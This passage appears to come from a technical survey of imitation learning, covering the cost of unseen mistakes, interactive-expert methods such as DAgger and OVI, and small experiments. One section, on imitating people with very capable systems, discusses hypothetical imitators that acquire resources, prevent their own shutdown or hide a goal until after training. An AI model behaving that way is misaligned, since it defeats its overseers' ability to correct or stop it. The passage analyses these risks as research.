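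How much care an expert takes indicates how large they believe the loss from a mistake to be. In a simplified case, suppose each level of care reduces the reward by 1 point and halves the chance of a random move, and a quarter of random moves lead over the cliff, which loses L points. Raising care from level k − 1 to k reduces the expected loss by L/4 × 2⁻ᵏ, so it is worthwhile if L is at least 4 × 2ᵏ. An expert who stops at level 10 therefore believes that L is between 4,096 and 8,192, and both limits double with each further level. If the expert always chooses the highest level available, the demonstrations give only a lower limit on L.

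The researchers first tried a method that ignores care but would recover the reward with unlimited data. Even with 10,000 computer-generated runs, it greatly underestimated the penalty for falling. With 14 levels of care, 100 runs of the optimal policy were enough to show that the penalty was severe. This learner limited rewards to a maximum size of 1,000 and preferred rewards that made the expert's actions much better than the alternatives, so the limit may have affected the size of the penalty it inferred.

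They also collected ten runs from a human player, one of the researchers, who knew the game well and took more care by holding down a key for longer. The inferred rewards varied considerably but still showed a severe penalty for falling. Outside a game, people don't report a level of care, so Hanslope and Aitchison suggest using speed as a substitute.

This is the only evidence in this section that shows how bad an event would be if it never occurs in the demonstrations. But it reflects the expert's beliefs. A driver won't slow down for a hazard they don't know about, and if a driver slows down everywhere, every place will look dangerous.

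### Imitating people with very capable systems

Small errors matter most if the imitator is capable enough to do something irreversible, and researchers disagree about whether imitating people would be safe in that case. Krueger (2019) argues in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* that it might not be. People make many decisions by planning, so a flexible model that imitates those decisions well will probably learn to plan too. It is unlikely to learn exactly the same planning process, and a slightly different one might lead it to pursue goals that people don't share.

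In Krueger's example, a person plans only a limited time ahead, and an imitator learns to plan without that limit. Suppose option A gives 1 point per step, while option B gives nothing for 50 steps and 3 points per step after that. Someone who looks 60 steps ahead chooses A, because it gives 60 points in that time and B gives only 30. A planner with no limit chooses B. If no decision in the training data has consequences beyond 60 steps, both planners fit the data equally well, and the one without a limit may be simpler to describe. For a powerful system, option B could be acquiring resources or preventing people from switching it off.

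Krueger is uncertain how serious the problem is. The imitator's mistakes may be harmless, and developers could use only types of model that are unlikely to plan. People may also base their decisions on information the imitator doesn't have, in which case it could learn something quite different from their planning process.

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue from how humans behave. No human has ever taken control of humanity, and very few would accept human extinction. A system that did either would be an extremely poor imitation of a person and easy to distinguish from one. Training an advanced imitator tends to make it harder to distinguish from people, so they argue that anyone who predicts such an outcome should explain carefully why training would fail.

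They interpret Krueger as saying that "achieve X optimally" is often a simpler description of human behaviour than "achieve X as a human would". They reply that the imitator has to explain all its training data, and that a model that acts like a person in most situations and like an optimal planner in a few would be needlessly complicated. An optimal planner also wouldn't fit the data in those few situations, because no person has ever pursued an everyday goal by first taking over the world to ensure success.

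Krueger's post relies more on imperfect copying than on the simplicity of optimal plans. Cohen and Hutter discuss a similar idea, in which a model settles on a wrong explanation that differs only slightly from the right one, though they don't attribute it to Krueger. They answer that training selects explanations for how well they fit the data, not for how closely they resemble a better one. If a small change would improve the fit, an advanced algorithm will probably make it.

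The disagreement therefore depends on whether the data would expose a small error in the planning process before it caused serious harm. Cohen and Hutter's answer works if people often face decisions where limited and unlimited planners would choose differently. This is plausible, since people regularly pass up chances to gain money or influence that an unlimited planner would take. Krueger's concern remains if such decisions are rare in the data, or if the two planners differ only when the system has options that no person in the data ever had.

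Training on a finite dataset also gives only weak evidence against very rare errors. Suppose an imitator gives a disastrous action a probability of one in a million at every decision and otherwise matches people perfectly. This lowers the probability it assigns to a million recorded human decisions by a factor of only about 2.7. The error matters a great deal if one such action can cause a disaster. But taking control of humanity would require many unusual actions in sequence, and independent errors at this rate would almost never produce one. An error in the imitator's planning could produce the whole sequence, because every action would follow from the same plan.

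Cohen and Hutter also consider a model with a hidden goal that imitates people during training and behaves differently afterwards. They expect training to remove the part that pursues the goal, because it does not make the imitation more accurate, but they say this argument is not conclusive and depends on the model's design. Their overall conclusion applies only to imitators. They consider systems trained to plan competently over the long term much more dangerous, and recommend that regulators restrict those systems without placing the same burden on imitation learning.

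## Collecting the missing action values

Once a developer knows which action values the demonstrations leave out, they can ask the expert about them, try the actions, or make assumptions about the values' form. Asking takes the expert's time, and trying an action can cause the loss that the trial is meant to measure. Assumptions need no new data, but the guarantees fail if the assumptions are false.

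### Asking for actions or for costs

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* introduces DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The algorithm first trains a policy on the demonstrations by behavioural cloning. It then runs that policy and records the states it reaches, and the expert says what to do in each one. The algorithm adds these answers to all the earlier data, trains a new policy on the combined data, and repeats. On the ledge, an imitator that falls and stays down would get the answer "climb" after its first fall.

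AggreVaTe, which Ross and Bagnell introduced in 2014, runs the current policy up to a randomly chosen step and tries an action there. The expert then takes over, and the algorithm records the total cost from that action to the end of the episode. Each run gives one sample of Qᴱ(s,a), the expert's action value. The algorithm trains the next policy on all the samples so far to choose actions with a low expected cost. The method requires a way to score the rest of the episode, or an expert who can estimate the score.

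The difference matters when the imitator has to make some mistakes. Suppose a robot passes one junction per episode. The expert turns left at 90 per cent of junctions, where turning right is a detour that loses 1 point. The expert turns right at the other 10 per cent, because turning left there leads to a staircase and loses 50 points. The robot's camera can't distinguish the two kinds of junction, so the robot has to use one rule for both.

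| Rule | Disagreements with the expert per episode | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Always turn left | 0.1 | 0.1 × 50 = 5 |
| Always turn right | 0.9 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |

If DAgger queries the expert at 100 junctions, it gets about 90 answers of "left" and 10 of "right". A learner that minimises disagreement turns left every time and loses 5 points per episode. The expert would give the same answers if the staircase lost the robot only 1 point, even though turning left would then be the better rule. In AggreVaTe's samples, turning left loses 5 points on average and turning right loses 0.9, so it learns to turn right. The robot that turns right does better but has the larger occupancy distance, because it departs from the expert at nine junctions out of ten.

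The guarantees differ in the same way. DAgger's bound on the gap multiplies the number of disagreements in the imitator's own states by the recoverability constant H, which is 50 here. The bound is 5 points for turning left and 45 for turning right, which ranks the two rules in the wrong order. AggreVaTe's bound adds up the expected losses, so it doesn't need H. Both bounds include a term for imperfect learning, which shrinks as the number of rounds grows.

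### Learning values layer by layer

Viano and colleagues show that the expert's actions can be enough if the developer knows something about the form of the expert's values. Their algorithm, OVI (On-Policy Value-Based Imitation Learning), starts with a set of candidate value functions, such as all those a particular neural network can represent. The set must contain Qᴱ, but the learner need not be able to represent the expert's policy.

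OVI learns a separate rule for each step of the episode, starting with step 1. For step t, it does the following:

1. Run the finished rules for steps 1 to t − 1 many times, and record the state reached at step t in each run.
2. Ask the expert for an action in each of these states.
3. Start with a rule that gives every action the same probability.
4. Find the candidate Q under which the expert's answers beat the current rule by the most, on average.
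5. Multiply the probability of each action by exp(η × Q(s,a)), where η sets the size of the update, and rescale the probabilities so that they sum to one.
6. Repeat the search for a candidate and the update K times, then use the average of the K rules for step t.

The order matters because the states at step t depend only on the rules for earlier steps. Once those rules are final, the expert's answers apply to the states the finished imitator will reach. If OVI trained all the steps at once, each change to an early rule would alter the later states, and some of the answers would no longer apply.

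The guarantee follows from the imitator-state form of the performance difference lemma. Since Qᴱ is one of the candidates, the expert's advantage under Qᴱ can't exceed its largest advantage across the candidates. If that largest advantage is at most ε/T at every step, the true-reward gap is at most ε, so OVI doesn't have to identify the correct candidate. OVI is the on-policy action-value matching that Swamy and colleagues described, with an efficient algorithm and a limit on the number of queries.

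Leaving out constants and smaller logarithmic factors, the number of expert queries is

T⁵ × R⁴ × log(A) × log(|𝒬|/δ) / ε⁴,

where R is the largest possible total reward, A is the number of actions, |𝒬| is the number of candidates and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. The number of possible expert policies does not appear. For T = R = 100 and a gap of 1 point, however, the factors before the logarithms come to 10¹⁸. A variant called OVI+ reuses the expert's answers and collects fresh states without labels, which reduces this to T³R²/ε² = 10¹⁰ queries but still requires about 10¹⁸ runs. No developer could afford either, so the formulas mainly show what the number of queries depends on. Viano and colleagues also point out that the bounds for cloning and DAgger grow more slowly with T.

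An example from the paper shows how action values can be simpler than a policy. At the first of two steps, the learner sees a string of n random-looking bits and has three actions. Two are safe and equally good, and the third leads to a state that earns nothing. The expert chooses between the safe actions by a rule that depends on the bits. With n = 10 there are 1,024 possible strings and more than 2¹⁰¹³ possible rules, so a learner that copies the expert has to learn the expert's choice for each string. But the expert's action values are the same under every rule, and a set of functions with two parameters contains them. OVI moves probability from the unsafe action to the safe ones without learning which safe action the expert prefers.

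The result depends heavily on this assumption, because every candidate in that set already values the safe actions at least as highly as the unsafe one. A developer with less prior knowledge would need a larger set. Knowing the reward function isn't a substitute for this knowledge, because the reward identifies good states but not the actions that lead to them. Viano and colleagues prove that a learner who knows the reward exactly, and can query the expert, may still need at least X/(8ε) episodes when there are X rare starting states. With X = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, that is 12,500 episodes of only two steps each.

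### Why demonstrations are not enough for OVI's assumption

OVI's assumption is not enough for a learner that has only demonstrations. The proof by Viano and colleagues starts with a three-state task. In the start state, a direct action ends the task safely and a risky action leads to a junction with two actions. The second action at the junction loses 1 point in world 1, while the first does in world 2. The expert always takes the direct action, so the demonstrations are identical in both worlds.

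The expert would also choose correctly at the junction, so the direct and risky actions have the same value if the expert drives afterwards. Both candidates, one for each world, therefore assign the same value to the two starting actions. A learner whose action probabilities depend only on the candidate values takes each with probability 0.5. It reaches the junction half the time, and in at least one of the worlds it chooses wrongly there at least half the time. Its expected loss in that world is at least 0.25 points, even with unlimited demonstrations.

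Behavioural cloning would avoid this loss by copying the direct action. The full proof therefore uses many copies of the problem, each with its own starting state, and varies which action is direct. If a starting state is missing from the data, the learner can only guess which action is direct and then guess again at the junction, so it loses 0.25 on average. With X rare starting states, any offline method needs more than X/(32ε) demonstrations to guarantee an expected gap of at most ε. For X = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, that is more than 3,125 demonstrations, even though there are only two candidate value functions.

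With an interactive expert, a single query at any junction is enough, because the same action is correct at all of them. Viano and colleagues tested this by choosing between the two three-state worlds at random 500 times. OVI's gap fell to zero, while an offline method's gap stayed constant. They also compared OVI with DAgger in a version with many copies. OVI's reward gap shrank much faster than DAgger's, but the total variation between OVI's episodes and the expert's did not shrink. DAgger's episodes became more like the expert's because it kept learning which starting action the expert preferred. That choice did not affect the reward once the learner knew what to do at the junction.

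The offline method in that test was SPOIL (Saddle-Point Offline Imitation Learning). Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025), in *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right*, designed it for cases where the expert's policy is too complicated to represent, as a person's may be. Like OVI, SPOIL alternates between finding the candidate that most favours the expert and changing the policy, but it uses only the expert's recorded states. Its guarantee therefore uses the expert-state form of the lemma. Because the imitator's action values change with every update, the candidates must include the value function of every policy SPOIL might produce.

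This assumption is much stronger than OVI's, and the three-state problem violates it. The risky action is worth 1 point less than the direct one when followed by an imitator that always chooses wrongly at the junction. Neither candidate reflects this difference. Adding more candidates may not help, because it also increases the number of policies that SPOIL can produce.

The assumption holds in environments where every policy's action values are weighted sums of d known features. Moulin and colleagues prove that SPOIL then needs about d/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) demonstrations, ignoring constants and logarithms. For γ = 0.99 and a gap of 1 point, this is 100 million times d. For general sets of candidates, the bound grows as 1/((1 − γ)⁸ε⁴). SPOIL can also work under OVI's weaker assumption if the expert is optimal and its states cover those the learner will reach, but Viano and colleagues don't expect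 this to be easy to satisfy in practice.

### Experiments with narrow networks

Viano and colleagues tested narrower networks on four standard control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), swinging up a two-part arm (Acrobot), swinging up a pendulum and landing a spacecraft. Each expert was a network with two hidden layers of 64 units each. The imitators also had two hidden layers, with 64, 32, 16, 8, 4 or 2 units each. In CartPole, a policy network of the expert's size has about 4,600 parameters, and one with two units per hidden layer has 22.

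The offline methods received ten expert demonstrations. The interactive methods ran for ten rounds, and in each round the expert labelled states from one of the learner's episodes. The researchers trained each method 50 times with different random seeds.

| Method | Queries the expert | Learns action values | Result as the network narrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | No | No | Good at width 64 on all four tasks, then declines |
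| DAgger | Yes | No | Good at width 64 on all four tasks, then declines |
| SPOIL | No | Yes | Generally declines faster than OVI, especially in CartPole and Acrobot |
| OVI | Yes | Yes | Best across the range of widths, and still good at width 2 |

In CartPole and Acrobot, the two methods that learn action values did clearly better than cloning and DAgger. In the pendulum and spacecraft tasks, the two interactive methods did best. Learning action values and being interactive therefore both seem to contribute to OVI's advantage, but not equally in every task.

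Unlike the version of OVI in the theorem, the one in these experiments used the same network at every step instead of learning the steps in order, and it added the expert's own states to the learner's because this improved performance. The researchers tuned every method at full width and kept those settings for the smaller networks. The results support learning values from an interactive expert, but they don't test the query bound, and all four tasks are small.

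### When some mismatch is unavoidable

*Misspecification* means that the learner can't represent the expert's policy. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, give the examples of a self-driving car that can't recognise hand gestures and a humanoid robot whose body differs from a person's. Such a learner will make some mistakes however many demonstrations it has, and it needs to interact with the environment to find out which ones are serious.

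The same problem arises when developers train a small language model to imitate a large one. The state is the prompt and the text so far, and the action is the next *token*, a word or part of a word. On a math problem with a checkable answer, a token's action value is the probability that the large model reaches the right answer if it continues from that token. Replacing "so" with "therefore" may leave this probability at 0.9, while a wrong digit may reduce it to 0.1. A small model that can't match every choice should get the digits right and ignore the difference between the two words. Training it to match the large model's token probabilities doesn't directly distinguish tokens that affect the answer from tokens that don't.

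In this setting, a developer can easily estimate action values by letting the large model finish a partial answer several times and counting how often the final answer is correct. In on-policy distillation, the large model supplies token probabilities for text the small model has written, which is closer to DAgger. Viano and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Zhang and colleagues in which small models trained this way matched the large model's accuracy while their token probabilities remained very different. Viano and colleagues also suggest OVI for language models, because it would choose one token at a time instead of searching over whole answers, but they haven't tested it on them.

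A learner could try to avoid action values by choosing the available policy whose occupancy measure is closest to the expert's. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues analyse this method for learners who know the environment's dynamics. For rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the true-reward gap is at most 6T times the total variation distance between the closest available policy's occupancy measure and the expert's, plus an error from the limited data. If that distance is 0.1 and T = 100, the bound is at least 60 points out of 100. The method also has to compare every pair of policies, which is impossible with neural networks.

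Even with an expert who reports action values, a learner can't solve every misspecified problem efficiently. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues cite a theorem by Jia and colleagues in which the learner must choose from C policies, where C can be as large as 2ᵀ. In the worst case, the learner needs a number of queries proportional to C to find a nearly optimal policy, whether it queries an expert who gives exact values or a simulator that can start in any state. With T = 30, C can exceed a billion. OVI's guarantee doesn't contradict this, because OVI assumes a small set of candidate value functions and doesn't have to choose from a fixed list of policies.

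Espinosa-Dice and colleagues therefore add an assumption of their own. They compare the best action in each of the expert's states with the best that any single policy available to the learner can do across those states. The *policy completeness error*, written c below, is the largest average difference in value, over all the rewards and current policies under consideration. Their algorithm, GUITAR, trains a discriminator to supply a reward, as adversarial imitation does, but starts training episodes from chosen states instead of always starting at the beginning. With unlimited demonstrations, its guarantee is

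gap ≤ T × c + T² × e + T × √(log|ℛ|/n),

where e is the error in training the policy, |ℛ| is the number of possible rewards and n is the number of rounds. For T = 100 and c = 0.05, the first term is 5 points, and no amount of training removes it. Keeping the second term at 1 point requires e = 0.0001. With 1,000 possible rewards, keeping the last term at 1 point takes about 69,000 rounds.

The choice of starting states matters because the learner may be unable to reach some of the expert's states or to continue from them as the expert would. For example, a robot might learn to finish a backflip from the halfway point but never reach that point by itself. The researchers recommend adding states that a good policy for the learner's own body would visit, such as those in recordings of a less skilled robot of the same build.

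They tested this on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, with a barrier blocking the expert's route. GUITAR was the only interactive method that solved the maze. On simulated robots whose limbs differed in length from the expert's, it learned faster than standard adversarial imitation. In both tests, the extra states came from the best policy the learner could represent, which a developer wouldn't normally have. The researchers acknowledge that their measure doesn't account for whether a policy can recover from its mistakes.

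### Exploring states from which the imitator can recover

Without an expert to question, the imitator can still find out where its actions lead. *Beyond Conservatism* (Chen, Wang et al., 2026) studies how to use a limited number of steps in the real environment. Its method, RECON, learns a model of the environment's dynamics and trains the policy mostly inside that model. An earlier method, CMIL, does the same but penalises the policy for entering states where the model is uncertain. This penalty stops the policy from exploiting errors in the model, but it also leads CMIL to collect little data about what happens after a mistake.

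RECON keeps this cautious policy and trains a second one, the explorer, to collect data. The explorer earns a bonus for reaching states where the model is uncertain and the cautious policy can probably recover. To estimate the chance of recovery, RECON simulates five steps of the cautious policy from the explorer's final state. A discriminator then checks whether the behaviour in the last three steps resembles the expert's. In a real 500-step episode, the explorer controls 150 steps, in short bursts. The developer deploys only the cautious policy.

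The table gives average results from three training runs. Hopper and Walker show returns, and the other tasks show success rates in per cent.

| Task | CMIL | RECON | CMIL, delayed actions | RECON, delayed actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 905.8 | 909.1 | 408.5 | 596.2 |
| Walker | 421.2 | 593.9 | 133.0 | 184.9 |
| Open a drawer | 100.0 | 100.0 | 95.0 | 96.7 |
| Close a tap | 30.0 | 70.0 | 5.0 | 85.0 |
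| Press a handle | 75.0 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| Use a hammer | 0.0 | 2.5 | 8.3 | 26.3 |
| U-shaped maze | 40.0 | 45.0 | 36.7 | 44.2 |
| Point maze | 41.3 | 100.0 | 30.3 | 100.0 |

RECON did better than CMIL on most tasks, and by a wide margin on Walker, the tap and the point maze. It did slightly worse at pressing the handle under normal conditions. It also did worse on the drawer and the hammer when the robot was suddenly pushed or its response to commands was made stronger or weaker. Success there was 92.6 per cent with RECON against 100 per cent with CMIL on the drawer, and 3.9 against 10.0 per cent on the hammer. With only three runs, some of these differences may be due to chance. On the tap, for instance, RECON did better with delayed actions than without them.

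Chen and colleagues also removed the recoverability condition, so the explorer sought any uncertain state. Early learning was about as good, but later performance fell, most clearly on Walker and the point maze. This suggests that the benefit comes partly from where the explorer goes, not just from more varied data.

RECON's recoverability measure records whether the imitator can return to expert-like behaviour, but not how much reward it loses in the meantime, so it isn't an action value. In the earlier two-worlds example, RECON would rate the state after action b as recoverable whether b loses 1 point or 1,000. RECON also gives little bonus for exploring states the imitator can't return from, so it collects little evidence about irreversible mistakes. This makes exploration safer, but a developer has to learn about those mistakes another way.

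### What the missing values cost to collect

Expert time is often the main expense. Labelling every state in ten 500-step episodes takes 5,000 answers, or about seven hours at five seconds each. Labelling every twentieth state takes about 20 minutes. Viano and colleagues also kept the expert's answers only at regular intervals. A large model acting as the expert can label far more states, but running it also costs money.

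Trying actions can lose reward. In the two-worlds example, a single trial of b shows which world it is, but the trial loses 1,000 points in the harsh one. If AggreVaTe chooses turns at random at 100 of the robot's junctions, it sends the robot to the staircase about five times. DAgger isn't necessarily safer, because it has to run the imitator. A robot that always turns left would reach the staircase in about ten of 100 episodes unless someone stopped it. A simulator avoids the damage if it represents the hazard correctly.

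Instead of trying a dangerous action, a developer can ask the expert to estimate the loss. The estimate doesn't always have to be accurate. At the junction, turning right is the better rule if the staircase loses more than 9 points, because 0.1 × 9 = 0.9. If the expert guesses 20 instead of 50, the robot still turns right, but if the expert guesses 5, it turns left and loses 5 points per episode. It therefore helps to work out how large an error would change the decision before collecting precise values.

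Experts can also give the wrong action. Viano and colleagues describe a 2026 result by Sriraman and colleagues for data in which some recorded actions come from a different policy. Offline methods that copy the expert's policy can then need exponentially many examples, while an interactive method avoids this by asking the expert more questions. But if the expert consistently misjudges a hazard, repeating the question won't help, and the developer needs independent evidence.

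The table lists methods by what a developer has available. "Runs" means episodes of the imitator, in a simulator or in a real environment where mistakes are acceptable.

| Situation | Method | Main condition | What may remain unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs and a queryable expert; the imitator can represent the expert's policy | DAgger | Individual mistakes lose little if the expert takes over | How much each mistake loses |
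| Runs, an expert who can take over, and a score for the outcome | AggreVaTe | The score reflects the true reward | The value of actions nobody tries |
| Runs and a queryable expert, but no score; the imitator is simpler than the expert | OVI | The candidates include the expert's value function | Which candidate is correct |
| A simulator but no queryable expert | Adversarial imitation, with GUITAR's starting states if the imitator can't follow the expert | The discriminator can represent the true reward | Losses that the discriminator can't represent |
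| A limited number of real runs; no simulator or queryable expert | RECON | Mistakes that look recoverable lose little reward | The cost of irreversible mistakes |
| Demonstrations only; the imitator can represent the expert's policy | Behavioural cloning with log loss | Enough demonstrations for the size of the policy class | The value of every action the expert avoids |
| Demonstrations only; the imitator can't represent the expert's policy | SPOIL | The candidates include the value function of every policy SPOIL might produce | Whether that condition holds |
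| Demonstrations only; the imitator may take a dangerous action that they don't contain | Block the action, or estimate its worst loss from other evidence | Someone has identified the hazard | Hazards that nobody has listed |
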